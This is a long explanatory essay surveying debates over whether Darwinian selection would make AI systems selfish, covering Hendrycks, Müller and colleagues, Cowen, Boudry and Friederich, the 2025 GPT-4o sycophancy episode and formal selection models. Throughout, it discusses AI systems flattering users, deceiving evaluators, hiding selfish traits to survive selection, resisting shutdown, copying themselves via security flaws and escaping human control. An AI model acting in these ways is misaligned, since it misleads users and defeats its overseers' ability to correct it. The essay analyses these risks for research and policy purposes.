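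Hendrycks thinks AI easily meets Lewontin's conditions in this setting. Models will vary because customers such as an army, a hospital and an advertising agency will each adapt a general model to their own work. Variation is also useful because groups of differing models tend to make more accurate decisions than a single model. The main alternative, which he considers highly improbable, is that one trustworthy laboratory's system dominates the market, so that the intentions of its staff shape nearly all advanced AI.

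He uses the history of web browsers to illustrate retention and unequal fitness. Users left Internet Explorer as it became slow and incompatible with many websites, and Microsoft abandoned it. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design therefore spread into a competitor's product, even though browsers don't reproduce.

Hendrycks also argues that competition has already made AI less safe. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was more capable and harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities their developers had not predicted. This history is good evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance, but it does not show that the systems became more selfish. Hendrycks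 grants that there are economic incentives to make models safer, but he thinks the demand for performance has outweighed them.

The military part of the argument is harder to judge. An army wants agents that deceive the enemy and obey its own commanders, so its choices could favour both loyalty and skill at deception. Wars between major powers are also rare, so armies would choose most systems through exercises and procurement contests, where a system that only appears to work could do well.

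### Weak constraints and traits that help a system spread

Users may give an agent side-constraints, or rules about how it may pursue its goal. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught, or to risk getting caught only when the fine would be smaller than the profit. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. Hendrycks therefore expects agents with weaker constraints to generally perform better and to spread.

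This is convincing only if exposure is rare or cheap. Suppose that unnoticed rule-breaking adds 2% to a lineage's growth in a generation, while exposure halves the lineage because customers leave. All copies of a model share its reputation, so exposure hits them together and the growth factors multiply over time. If the chance of exposure in each generation is $p$, rule-breaking neither helps nor hurts the lineage in the long run when

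$$1.02^{\,1-p}\times 0.5^{\,p}=1,$$

which gives $p\approx 0.028$. The rule-breaker wins if exposure comes less often than about once in 36 generations, and loses if it comes more often. A small fine and a forgetful public would shift the balance towards rule-breaking. The result therefore depends on courts, journalists and customers as well as on competition.

Hendrycks lists several traits that could evolve independently in many lineages because they help a system spread. One is usefulness, but appearing useful may be enough. Developers train models by rewarding answers that people judge to be true. When the judges are wrong, this training rewards falsehoods that match their beliefs, which can produce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

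Self-preservation is another trait that competition could favor. A company will probably keep a system that is built into its daily operations longer than one it can easily switch off. This can happen even if the system has no desire to survive, just as companies keep ordinary payroll software that is too much trouble to replace. A more capable agent might also prolong its use deliberately, for example by persuading its operators that an off-switch makes it unreliable. Power-seeking could spread in a similar way, because an agent with more money and influence is better at its owner's tasks and better placed to secure its own further use.

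Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. In his sense, a system that automates a task and leaves someone unemployed is often behaving selfishly, because it spreads at that person's expense. Selection plainly can favour this kind of selfishness, and has done so since the first power looms. But looms remained under their owners' control, so this does not show that the most influential future agents would have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", as he claims. That stronger claim needs evidence that the traits that win customers also make systems resist the people who run them.

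### Why altruism would not extend to people

Natural selection has also produced a great deal of altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and worker ants spend their lives raising another ant's young. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour and argues that they would lead AI systems to help one another but not people.

Kin selection is the easiest to state exactly. By a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative if

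$$r\,b>c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper's reproduction, $b$ is the benefit to the relative's, and $r$ measures how closely they are related. It is one half for full siblings. Between an AI system and a human it is about zero, so no benefit to the human would be large enough. Hendrycks remarks that people are much more closely related to cows, and do not treat them well. Between two copies of the same model $r$ is 1, so selection would favour any help that gave the recipient more than it cost the helper. This is the condition of Shulman's superorganisms.

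Reciprocity, the exchange of favours, can lead unrelated individuals to cooperate, but only if each has something to offer. Hendrycks expects it to work while AI systems are about as capable as people and to fail once they are much more capable, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. Reputation has the same limit, because individuals benefit from looking helpful only to those whose help might matter later.

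Group selection favours groups whose members sacrifice themselves for one another. It would protect people only if groups containing both humans and AI systems outcompeted groups of AI systems alone, which Hendrycks thinks is unlikely once people slow a group down. Group selection can also make members hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help their own troop and attack others.

The last possibility is that very intelligent systems would work out that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and the systems act on them. He doubts that anyone should stake the future on all three conditions being met. Even a system that followed a familiar moral theory might be bad for people. A utilitarian system, aiming at the greatest total pleasure, might replace humans with digital minds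 that use less space and energy. A system that followed Kant's ethics would not lie to people or kill them, but it might not care whether they flourished.

These arguments give good reason not to expect AI systems to become kind to people on their own. However, we can infer little from them about a population whose reproduction people control, such as domestic dogs. Hendrycks treats deliberate incentives, constraints inside AI systems, and institutions around them as possible remedies.

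### Evolvable AI

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, made a related case in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They consider systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Szathmáry had earlier written a standard work with John Maynard Smith on the major transitions in evolution, in which life reorganized into new kinds of individual. The paper suggests that evolvable AI could be another such transition.

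Müller and colleagues distinguish two settings. In a *breeder scenario*, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an *ecosystem scenario*, systems compete in an open environment, and those that spread best become common. According to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, researchers already use the breeder approach on a small scale. For example, the program Promptbreeder generates variants of a language model's instructions and keeps those that work best. Müller and colleagues consider breeder scenarios less likely to end in catastrophe. They say that in ecosystem scenarios, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple systems. In Quillette, Boudry likens the distinction between the two scenarios to his own contrast between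 domestication and blind evolution, so the two sides differ mainly over how stable the breeder scenario is.

Müller and colleagues give several reasons to think it may not last. Cattle breeders have selected for milk and meat, which do not help a cow escape from a farm, and thousands of years of breeding have made livestock easier to control. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability. Müller and colleagues expect this to make systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Imperfect control would itself select for systems that evade it. A filter that catches most uncontrolled copying would leave the copies that get past it to multiply, just as an antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones.

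Testing has limits too. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, so rare failures may escape notice. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a trial of 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, and an honest, careful breeder could still choose that system. If customers then give it 100 million tasks a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day.

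Evolution among AI systems could also be faster and less random than in nature. Besides inheriting what their predecessors learned and testing their own redesigns, AI systems could borrow from other lineages. Bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species, and cancers reuse growth programs the body already contains. Language models have access to large libraries of public code, so a lineage could acquire a working tool for moving files between machines without evolving one. A rare and complicated ability that blind mutation might take a very long time to produce could appear in one step.

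Partly for this reason, Müller and colleagues expect danger before AI matches human intelligence. They give the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. People have comparable weaknesses, such as an appetite for sugar and a desire for affection, and Müller and colleagues note that chatbots can already exploit the desire for affection. AI could also cause harm without manipulating anyone. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen as they grew, which made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life. AI systems and people share resources such as energy, so an efficient enough AI replicator could do something similar.

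The rabies example shows that a simple replicator can exploit a clever host. But the virus evolved while reproducing freely, with nobody choosing which strains to keep, so the example supports a warning about ecosystem scenarios more than a prediction that breeding will turn into one. Müller and colleagues argue that deception could lead from breeding to an ecosystem scenario, because a system that influences people may obtain the means to copy itself, whether it became deceptive through training or selection. They also report that AI systems have already copied themselves onto other machines by exploiting security flaws, though they do not attribute this to evolution.

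Part of their case is precautionary. They think governments should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion when informed people disagree about whether a process could destroy human society. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators cannot apply it without measurements showing when a particular deployment has acquired enough replication, heredity and variation to require special controls.

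### Cowen's objection

Soon after Hendrycks's paper came out, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that it offered a string of verbal arguments, even though evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. Hendrycks had publicly put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen wanted to see the model behind that estimate.

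He proposed that such a model include two things. One was that people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. They had preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and he saw no general demand for ruthlessness, since few people want to hire ruthless assistants. The other was that people can pay for results. Economists study contracts between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent whose effort the principal cannot fully observe. If the agent does not mind risk, the principal can in theory set payments so that the agent does what is best for both. If the agent dislikes risk, it will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. Selection would also act against an AI system that shirked altogether, because people would stop investing in it.

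Cowen was right that Hendrycks's conclusion depends on who chooses and what they choose, but Cowen's two assumptions are weaker than they look. A contract for results works only if somebody can observe the results and the agent cares about the payment, and systems that evolve to please people may not help them.

### What ChatGPT's users rewarded

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

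OpenAI had added a reward based on whether users clicked a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off". But OpenAI went ahead because it had seen favourable results in A/B tests, in which different groups of users receive different versions.

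The clicks adjusted the weights of a single model during training, which is development rather than selection. The A/B tests were closer to natural selection, because users' preferences helped one version replace another. Selection among versions is routine, and the programmer Willison (2025) noted that GPT-4o had received five major updates by then. Users favoured the flattering version over a short period, but the trait they preferred in individual conversations damaged the product line, and public complaints led to the version's removal.

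In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had become attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company also made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it was too formal. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, when it said only about 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

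The episode illustrates Hendrycks's point about systems that people find hard to give up. Users' attachment kept GPT-4o running for six months after OpenAI had meant to retire it, and one of its traits passed to a successor through imitation. All this could have happened without GPT-4o trying to survive. The restored model was not the extreme version from April, and many people may have preferred it for ordinary reasons such as its writing style. The case is evidence that users can select for pleasantness against a developer's plans. It is not an example of a system escaping control, because OpenAI could still withdraw the model whenever it chose.

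Cowen's prediction that AI would evolve to please people was therefore fairly accurate, but flattery also pleased them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that users' choices favour submissive or sycophantic AI and give it no desire to dominate. The danger it describes comes from chatbots that confirm delusions and have encouraged some people towards psychosis or suicide, which is a serious harm but a different one from the loss of human control.

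### Models in which people do the choosing

Economists and biologists have since supplied models of the kind Cowen wanted. In October 2023 his blog posted the abstract of one (Marginal Revolution, 2023), *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024). The paper describes an economy of profit-maximizing firms that use AI to automate production, including the production and promotion of AI itself. Some machines distort production in favour of more machines. If firms cannot see perfectly what their machines do, these self-promoting machines destabilize every efficient arrangement, and the only stable competitive outcome leaves people with catastrophically little to consume. Competition between firms does not correct the problem, because competition depends on what the firms can see.

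Harris makes human choice explicit, since people allocate the computing power in his model, but they do not control which descendants a program designs. Programs may redesign themselves so thoroughly that they never return to an earlier form. A program that is fit today can therefore found a lineage that fails, and without further assumptions average fitness may even fall to zero. Harris proves that fitness rises to the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants like itself. (Lo and Zhao's model does not help with Cowen's first point, since Lo and Zhao leave out selection by the organisations that develop and deploy AI.)

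Harris then considers human judges who can be fooled. If a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability $u$ and its skill at deceiving its judges $d$, selection increases both. The Price equation makes the reason clear. With no mutation, average deception changes in each generation by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u+d,\;d)}{\bar f}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)+\mathrm{Cov}(u,d)}{\bar f}.$$

The variance of $d$ is positive as long as programs differ in deceptiveness, so deception increases unless the more deceptive programs are also sufficiently less capable.

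For example, suppose there are equal numbers of four kinds of system, each either capable or incapable and either deceptive or honest. The growth factor per generation is 1.00 for incapable honest systems. Capability adds 0.10 and deception adds 0.05, so the factor for capable deceivers is 1.15. Over the first ten generations, the capable honest systems rise from 25% to 28% of the total, so an early observer might conclude that honesty was doing well. After 50 generations, however, they have fallen to 10%, while the capable deceivers hold 89% and the incapable deceivers less than 1%.

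Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. In the example, this would remove the advantage of deception, so the capable deceivers would stay equal in number to the capable honest systems. To reduce the deceivers' share, the people in charge would have to detect and penalize deception, or train it out of each generation.

### Whether the most adopted system is the most selfish

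Whether selection makes AI more selfish thus depends on the covariance between selfishness and adoption, that is, on whether selfish systems win more adoption than others. This can differ between markets, as an experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows. The experiment ran populations of twenty agents that solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. Bankrupt agents disappeared, and the model wrote a prompt for each replacement by varying that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

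One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token, or fragment of text, that an agent produced. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less skipped steps they needed to get the answer right. Successful prompts in the first market included instructions to double-check calculations. Those in the second included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs of the second market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

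The agents received no feedback and did not know the rules, so none of them could have been scheming. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though the change was not statistically significant. The collapse in the token market therefore came from selection, not from a tendency of the model to write worse prompts.

The researchers say that cheap, useless agents resemble the selfish ones Hendrycks describes. But the market that produced them paid in full for wrong answers, and a real customer who checked the answers would not. The first market, where the most successful agents were also the most helpful, is the better comparison when customers do check. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that buyers often cannot verify the work or don't bother, and that most real systems do pay for tokens. They tested one model on one kind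 of task, so the experiment cannot show how common either situation is, but it does show that putting a price on one trait can ruin another that nobody meant to change.

A company has good reason to reject an agent that cheats it, if it can tell, but less reason to reject one that cheats its competitors or quietly pollutes a river. Competition could therefore spread agents that serve their owners faithfully and harm everyone else. Such agents would be selfish by Hendrycks's definition and might do enormous damage, but they would still stop when their owners switched them off. Boudry and Friederich accordingly doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish traits while intelligent people are planning the selection. A market would favour systems that resist their own buyers only if the buyers overlooked the resistance or depended on the systems too heavily to give them up.

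## The view that AI systems are bred by humans and need not become selfish

Boudry and Friederich published *The Selfish Machine* in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025 as a reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems vary, inherit traits from earlier systems and spread at unequal rates, and that blind competition tends to produce selfish creatures. But they argue that competition among AI systems is not blind, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw, and most of these people want obedient ones. The two began with different views of AI and reached a position roughly midway between them. Friederich now worries less that evolution will make AI selfish, though he still fears other kinds of catastrophe, while Boudry takes evolutionary dangers more seriously than he did.

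### Darwinian spaces

Their framework comes from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. The book places each evolving population in an abstract *Darwinian space*, whose dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Typical animal populations reproduce accurately but not perfectly and change in small steps. They also have a smooth fitness landscape, which means that a small change in an organism usually makes a small difference to its number of offspring. Empires are only a marginal case, because strong ones grow and weak ones disappear but none reproduce. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they spread at unequal rates but never mutate.

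AI systems differ from typical animals on several of these dimensions. Animal cells make at most about one lasting error for every ten billion DNA letters they copy. Copies of a computer file are usually exact, so variation among AI systems must come mainly from retraining and redesign. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks does not make clear which source of variation he expects to matter most.

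Developers may also replace most of a design between one version and the next, and Harris expects AI descendants to differ greatly from their parents after a single generation. An animal population has to evolve step by step, but engineers who partly understand a system can move directly to a very different design.

Inheritance is also less orderly among AI systems than among animals. Most animals inherit their genes only from their parents, which biologists call vertical inheritance. AI developers also borrow from competitors, which is horizontal inheritance, so lineages mix. Boudry and Friederich think that this weakens natural selection. One reason might be that a feature everyone has copied no longer gives any lineage an advantage. But horizontal inheritance has also spread antibiotic resistance among bacteria, so it is not reassuring in itself.

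Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension. Such agents can intervene both when they create variants and when they choose which ones to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think the choice matters more. Early farmers could not produce the mutations they wanted, but they still turned wild plants into crops by choosing among the mutations that occurred. Darwin drew the same contrast between human and natural selection in the *Origin of Species*, where he wrote that "Man selects only for his own good" and nature only for the good of the organism.

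### The charge of equivocation

Hendrycks writes in an appendix that Lewontin's conditions "establish that natural selection would be present and distort the AI population", to the detriment of humans. He also sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection, because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it makes no difference to whether the conditions hold, but say it makes all the difference to which traits spread. They accuse him of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". The argument they attack runs as follows:

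1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so they undergo natural selection.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.
3. AI systems will therefore tend to become selfish.

The first step is true if natural selection includes selection by breeders, but the second step is true only of blind selection, so the conclusion does not follow.

Dogs are a counterexample to the claim that Lewontin's conditions lead to selfishness. The conditions held both for the breeds that became meek and for the fighting breeds, which attack strangers and occasionally their owners. The results differed because the breeders wanted different things. Boudry and Friederich consider it misleading to describe a cocker spaniel's genes as selfishly using floppy ears to manipulate people, since people's fondness for floppy ears already explains why the genes spread.

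The objection is sound against any direct inference from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness. But Hendrycks also argues that companies and armies would choose agents with weak constraints because such agents perform better. That argument is about what the breeders want, so distinguishing breeding from blind selection does not refute it.

Breeding has limits even in dogs, which still bite and resist going to the vet. Cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. Boudry thinks developers should aim for more docile AI than this, like the cow in a Douglas Adams novel that recommends cuts of its own shoulder to diners. AI may be easier to tame because it has no wild ancestor. A reader of one of Boudry's essays added that even feral AI might stay fairly docile, as feral dogs do. However, language models learn from text written by people, who do have wild ancestors,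 so developers may still have wild traits to breed out.

The comparison also assumes that human control tamed animals. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this test most house cats are only partly domesticated. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, dispute the common assumption that domestic species are those under human control, because these species arose from a wider range of relationships with people. Boudry and Friederich can still define domesticated AI as they like, but if some animals became domestic without much human control, the history of domestication is weaker evidence that control produces tameness.

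### Aviation and nuclear power

Hendrycks could reply that developers will breed dangerous systems even if they don't want to, because a cautious company loses to a reckless one. Boudry and Friederich answer with the examples of aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer under competition. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers care about safety, so airlines advertise their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected rival operators to cut corners. The calculated risk of damage to reactor cores fell over the decades, and nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents.

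These cases show that competition need not erode safety, but it did not make these industries safe by itself. Boudry and Friederich also credit regulation, liability law and a better understanding of the physics. Boudry thinks the main reason for the nuclear industry's safety, apart from the technology's intrinsic safety, was public fear of radiation, which led to rules so strict that reactors became slow and expensive to build. An industry with weaker rules and a less frightened public might have developed differently.

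Boudry and Friederich raise two difficulties with their own view. The first is that engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, and guard against each, whereas general-purpose AI could cause harm in far more ways, from helping someone make a biological weapon to seizing computing power. They reply that wide use also brings many kinds of testing, and that none of the testers would be selecting for selfishness. The second is that developers don't understand how their systems work inside. They answer that breeders knew nothing about DNA until recently and still got the animals they wanted, although breeding potatoes sometimes made them poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene.

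Airline passengers could die in a crash, so they want the same safety that everyone else wants, but a company that buys an AI agent may profit from it while other people suffer the harm. Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect, since a reactor endangers its neighbours, and it needed strict regulation. Plane crashes are also obvious and limited, and the industry survives to learn from each one, which might not be true if an AI system began to copy itself across the internet. An AI system might also behave differently when it is being inspected, which an aircraft does not do.

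In an arms race, soldiers and governments do the selecting instead of consumers. Boudry argues that even hostile governments want weapons that kill their enemies, not weapons that might turn on their makers. This is a good reason to expect armies to select for obedience, but an obedient weapon can still kill a great many people. Boudry and Friederich accept this and warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe".

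### Whether a system could hide its traits

Breeders can select only for traits they can observe. Advanced AI systems may have what researchers call situational awareness, meaning they know what they are, how developers trained them and how people will judge them. A selfish system with this knowledge could pretend to be docile in order to survive selection.

Boudry and Friederich agree that selfish systems with situational awareness would probably subvert their own domestication. But they point out that a system needs to be selfish already to have this motive, so the objection seems to assume the selfishness that the evolutionary argument was supposed to explain. They add that for the process to be Darwinian, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish than the last without the designers taking effective action. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

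This argument is a good reply to the claim that selection alone would turn obedient systems into selfish ones. But selection never creates the variants it acts on. Training could produce the first selfish AI system, just as mutations produced both the meek and the aggressive dogs that breeders chose between. Training already has side effects of this kind. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then misbehaved in unrelated ways.

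Selfish behaviour might also come from instrumental reasoning. A system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is switched off. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside as beyond the scope of their paper, and Boudry has since called it weak and speculative. But if the argument is right, a system could be deceptive without valuing its own survival for its own sake. For example, a system that cared too much about patients' privacy might hide this from developers who would otherwise retrain it.

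Nor does each system have to be more selfish than its parent. It is enough that the share of selfish systems rises. Suppose that in every generation retraining makes 1% of the successors of honest systems secretly selfish, that selfish systems spread 5% faster, and that developers catch and discard a fraction $d$ of them before anyone copies them. The growth of selfish systems relative to honest ones is then

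$$1.05\,(1-d).$$

If developers catch 20%, this is 0.84, and selfish systems level off at about 6% of the population. If they catch only 2%, it is about 1.03, and selfish systems eventually take over, as they do at any detection rate below about 4.8%. Boudry and Friederich doubt that selfishness would help a system spread at all while people do the selecting. But even without the 5% advantage, selfish systems would reach half the population if developers caught only 2%, because retraining would keep producing them.

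The figures are invented, but they show why the origin of selfishness matters less than the reply suggests. Deliberate concealment would lower $d$, and Harris finds that selection can favour deception when programs can fool their judges. Rana and Singh argue that deception becomes more serious when deceptive variants can persist and undergo selection across many deployments.

### Boudry's dispute with Müller and colleagues

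Müller and colleagues published their warning about evolvable AI in April 2026, and Boudry answered it in his Quillette essay. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives a fuller version of his answer, and its title alludes to Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice and his enchanted brooms. *Domesticated, Not Feral*, a condensed version published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, argues that Müller and colleagues overstated how close a dangerous form of evolution was.

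One of their objections was that nobody is in overall charge of the breeding. When developers publish a model's weights, hobbyists, customers and competitors can all modify it and decide which versions survive, which looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan. He thinks a variety of breeders makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type, just as dogs became many breeds.

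Variety among breeders protects less when they all face the same cost. For example, in Pilgrim and colleagues' market that charged agents for every token, a single founding lineage of cheap, inaccurate agents made up 93% of the population on average by the end. In the market that fined agents for wrong answers, the leading lineage made up only 47%.

Müller and colleagues also warned that some users would select for engagement, for evading filters or for skill at attacking computers. Boudry answers that these users would still be breeders, and compares them with tobacco companies that design addictive cigarettes. Calling them breeders is reasonable, and it means that laws can target the people responsible, but it does not lessen the harm such systems do.

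Their main worry was that selection for intelligence would make AI harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming less obedient. That is true, but chess programs are a poor test, because nothing they learn from playing chess would help them persuade an operator or break into a server. General agents learn both skills through ordinary work.

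The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. It tests each new version and keeps an archive of agents to build on. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards uncontrolled evolution. Boudry points out that humans chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce.

But human tests are a safeguard only if they measure what people want. In Lo and Zhao's model of agent-directed evolution, if the evaluator that scores the agents' variants has the wrong target, the scores keep improving while the agents' behaviour settles on something other than what people intended. Generating more variants speeds this up. Natural selection acts on actual results, so in this model it can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. Intelligent direction can therefore be worse than blind selection when the agents are working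 towards the wrong target.

In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues appealed to precaution, to the leverage that deception gives AI systems over people, and to evidence of autonomous copying. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He is more sympathetic to a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so they disagree less in practice than in theory.

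Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive. They have learned from human writing, so they produce deceptive text where a story would call for it. A moth with misleading wing patterns doesn't intend to deceive either, but its genes spread if the patterns work. Boudry thinks language models are different because their future copies do not depend on whether they fool anyone after release. When models behave deceptively, companies retrain them.

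The flattering version of GPT-4o is a partial counterexample, because telling users pleasant falsehoods helped it spread for a while. OpenAI withdrew it, as Boudry would expect, but only after the flattery had become obvious.

Boudry also says that a language model will never do anything unless someone asks it a question. This describes chatbots better than the agents of 2026. In September, according to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its agents had taken about 88 hours to produce a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People had given the agents this goal, so this is not evidence that they have drives of their own. But a system that pursues one goal for days has more opportunity to treat a shutdown as an obstacle than one that answers a question and stops.

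Boudry grants that people will have to judge complicated systems by their outward behaviour, but says that breeders judged dogs the same way for thousands of years. AI differs in scale, because all the copies of a model may share the same hidden fault, whereas a dog that seems gentle and then bites harms one person at a time.

### If AI systems escaped human control

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems, which would copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, could evolve over many generations to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a jungle and lets millions of robots fight over a factory that builds copies of the winners. They cannot rule out that someone might hold such a contest deliberately or that AI systems might escape by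 accident. Boudry now thinks it plausible that feral AI will appear at some point.

Selection among AI systems could still be guided after they escaped human control. Boudry and Friederich suggest that superintelligent systems would plan their own successors instead of leaving them to chance. But lineages that planned their successors would still compete with each other, just as companies that plan their products carefully still compete, and many fail. Bostrom's argument depends only on some lineages spreading faster than others, whether or not they planned to. AI systems would also use their foresight for their own aims, so letting them breed their successors would not protect people unless the systems already cared about people.

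Boudry and Friederich also think that blind selection may be losing its influence over life on Earth. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals, people control how livestock breed, and birth and death rates have fallen in many countries. Bostrom instead sees low birth rates as a sign that human desires have not yet adapted to modern conditions. Even when mortality is low, selection continues as long as some people have more children than others for reasons their children tend to inherit.

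Boudry does not expect feral AI to end the world. Some computer viruses change their own code to avoid detection, but security companies have kept up with them for decades. Parasites also rarely drive their hosts extinct. He acknowledges that humans wiped out several species of large animals, but those animals could not match human intelligence, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI systems working for people.

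However, an arms race can do enormous damage without ending in extinction. Boudry's defence also requires domesticated systems that are about as capable as the feral ones and have no hidden reason to side with them. The first requirement depends on how quickly a feral lineage could improve, and Boudry thinks a sudden leap ahead is very unlikely. The second depends on how well people can detect what AI systems conceal.

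## The view that dependence on humans could make helping them pay

Boudry and Friederich rely on people to decide which AI systems reproduce. Samuel Butler had earlier hoped that machines would treat people kindly because the machines needed them, which would require less human control. AI systems need chips, electricity, repairs and customers. While humans supply these, a lineage that helps people might spread faster than one that does not. Lo and Zhao work out when this would happen, and find that dependence is not enough unless humans also give more support to the lineages that have helped them.

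Their model divides AI activity into two kinds. Helpful instances use part of their resources to provide a service to people, such as public health or infrastructure maintenance. Self-directed instances use all of theirs to copy themselves. Lo and Zhao call the helpful kind "aligned", but they use the word to describe a system's behaviour, not its goals. Each lineage passes its proportion of helpful activity on to its descendants.

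### Why benefits to everyone cannot favour the helper

Suppose one lineage spends a fifth of its resources on curing diseases. People live longer, earn more and build more data centres. If they rent these to whichever AI system pays most, every lineage gains from the extra hardware, but only the helpful one has given up resources to produce it. Its rivals grow faster, so its share shrinks even while the total grows. In the model, selection therefore removes helpfulness whenever human support for a lineage doesn't depend on how it behaves, no matter how much AI as a whole needs humanity to prosper.

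A helpful lineage needs some benefit that its rivals do not get, and the simplest is payment. Let $c$ be the fraction of ordinary growth that a helpful instance gives up, and $B$ the size of the reward, also as a fraction of ordinary growth. Let $s$ be people's accuracy: the chance that they reward a helpful instance, and also the chance that they refuse a self-directed one. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours complete helpfulness if

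$$(2s-1)\,B\ \ge\ c .$$

With $s=1/2$, people give rewards at random, so no reward is large enough for selection to favour helping. If helping reduces a system's growth by 20% and people judge correctly 80% of the time, the reward must be worth at least a third of ordinary growth. The inequality has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with accuracy of judgement in place of relatedness.

### Restoration after a shared failure

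Selection can favour some helpfulness even if people don't reward it in ordinary times. Copies of one model share weights and often data centres, so a single fault or power shortage could stop them all. If people then restart only the helpful instances, helpfulness improves an instance's chance of surviving such a failure.

The measure of long-run success is again the expected logarithm of the growth factor, which here is a lineage's average offspring per instance. Let $f$ be the helpful share of a lineage's activity. In circumstances $\omega$, which occur with probability $p_\omega$, a helpful instance leaves $x_\omega$ successors and a self-directed one $y_\omega$. The long-run growth rate is

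$$g(f)=\sum_\omega p_\omega \ln\!\big(f\,x_\omega+(1-f)\,y_\omega\big).$$

An illustrative case has one failure every ten periods on average. In the other nine, helpful instances multiply by 1.2 and self-directed ones by 1.5. When the failure strikes, humans restore the helpful instances, whose factor is 1, and none of the others, whose factor is 0. Then

$$g(f)=0.9\ln(1.5-0.3f)+0.1\ln f ,$$

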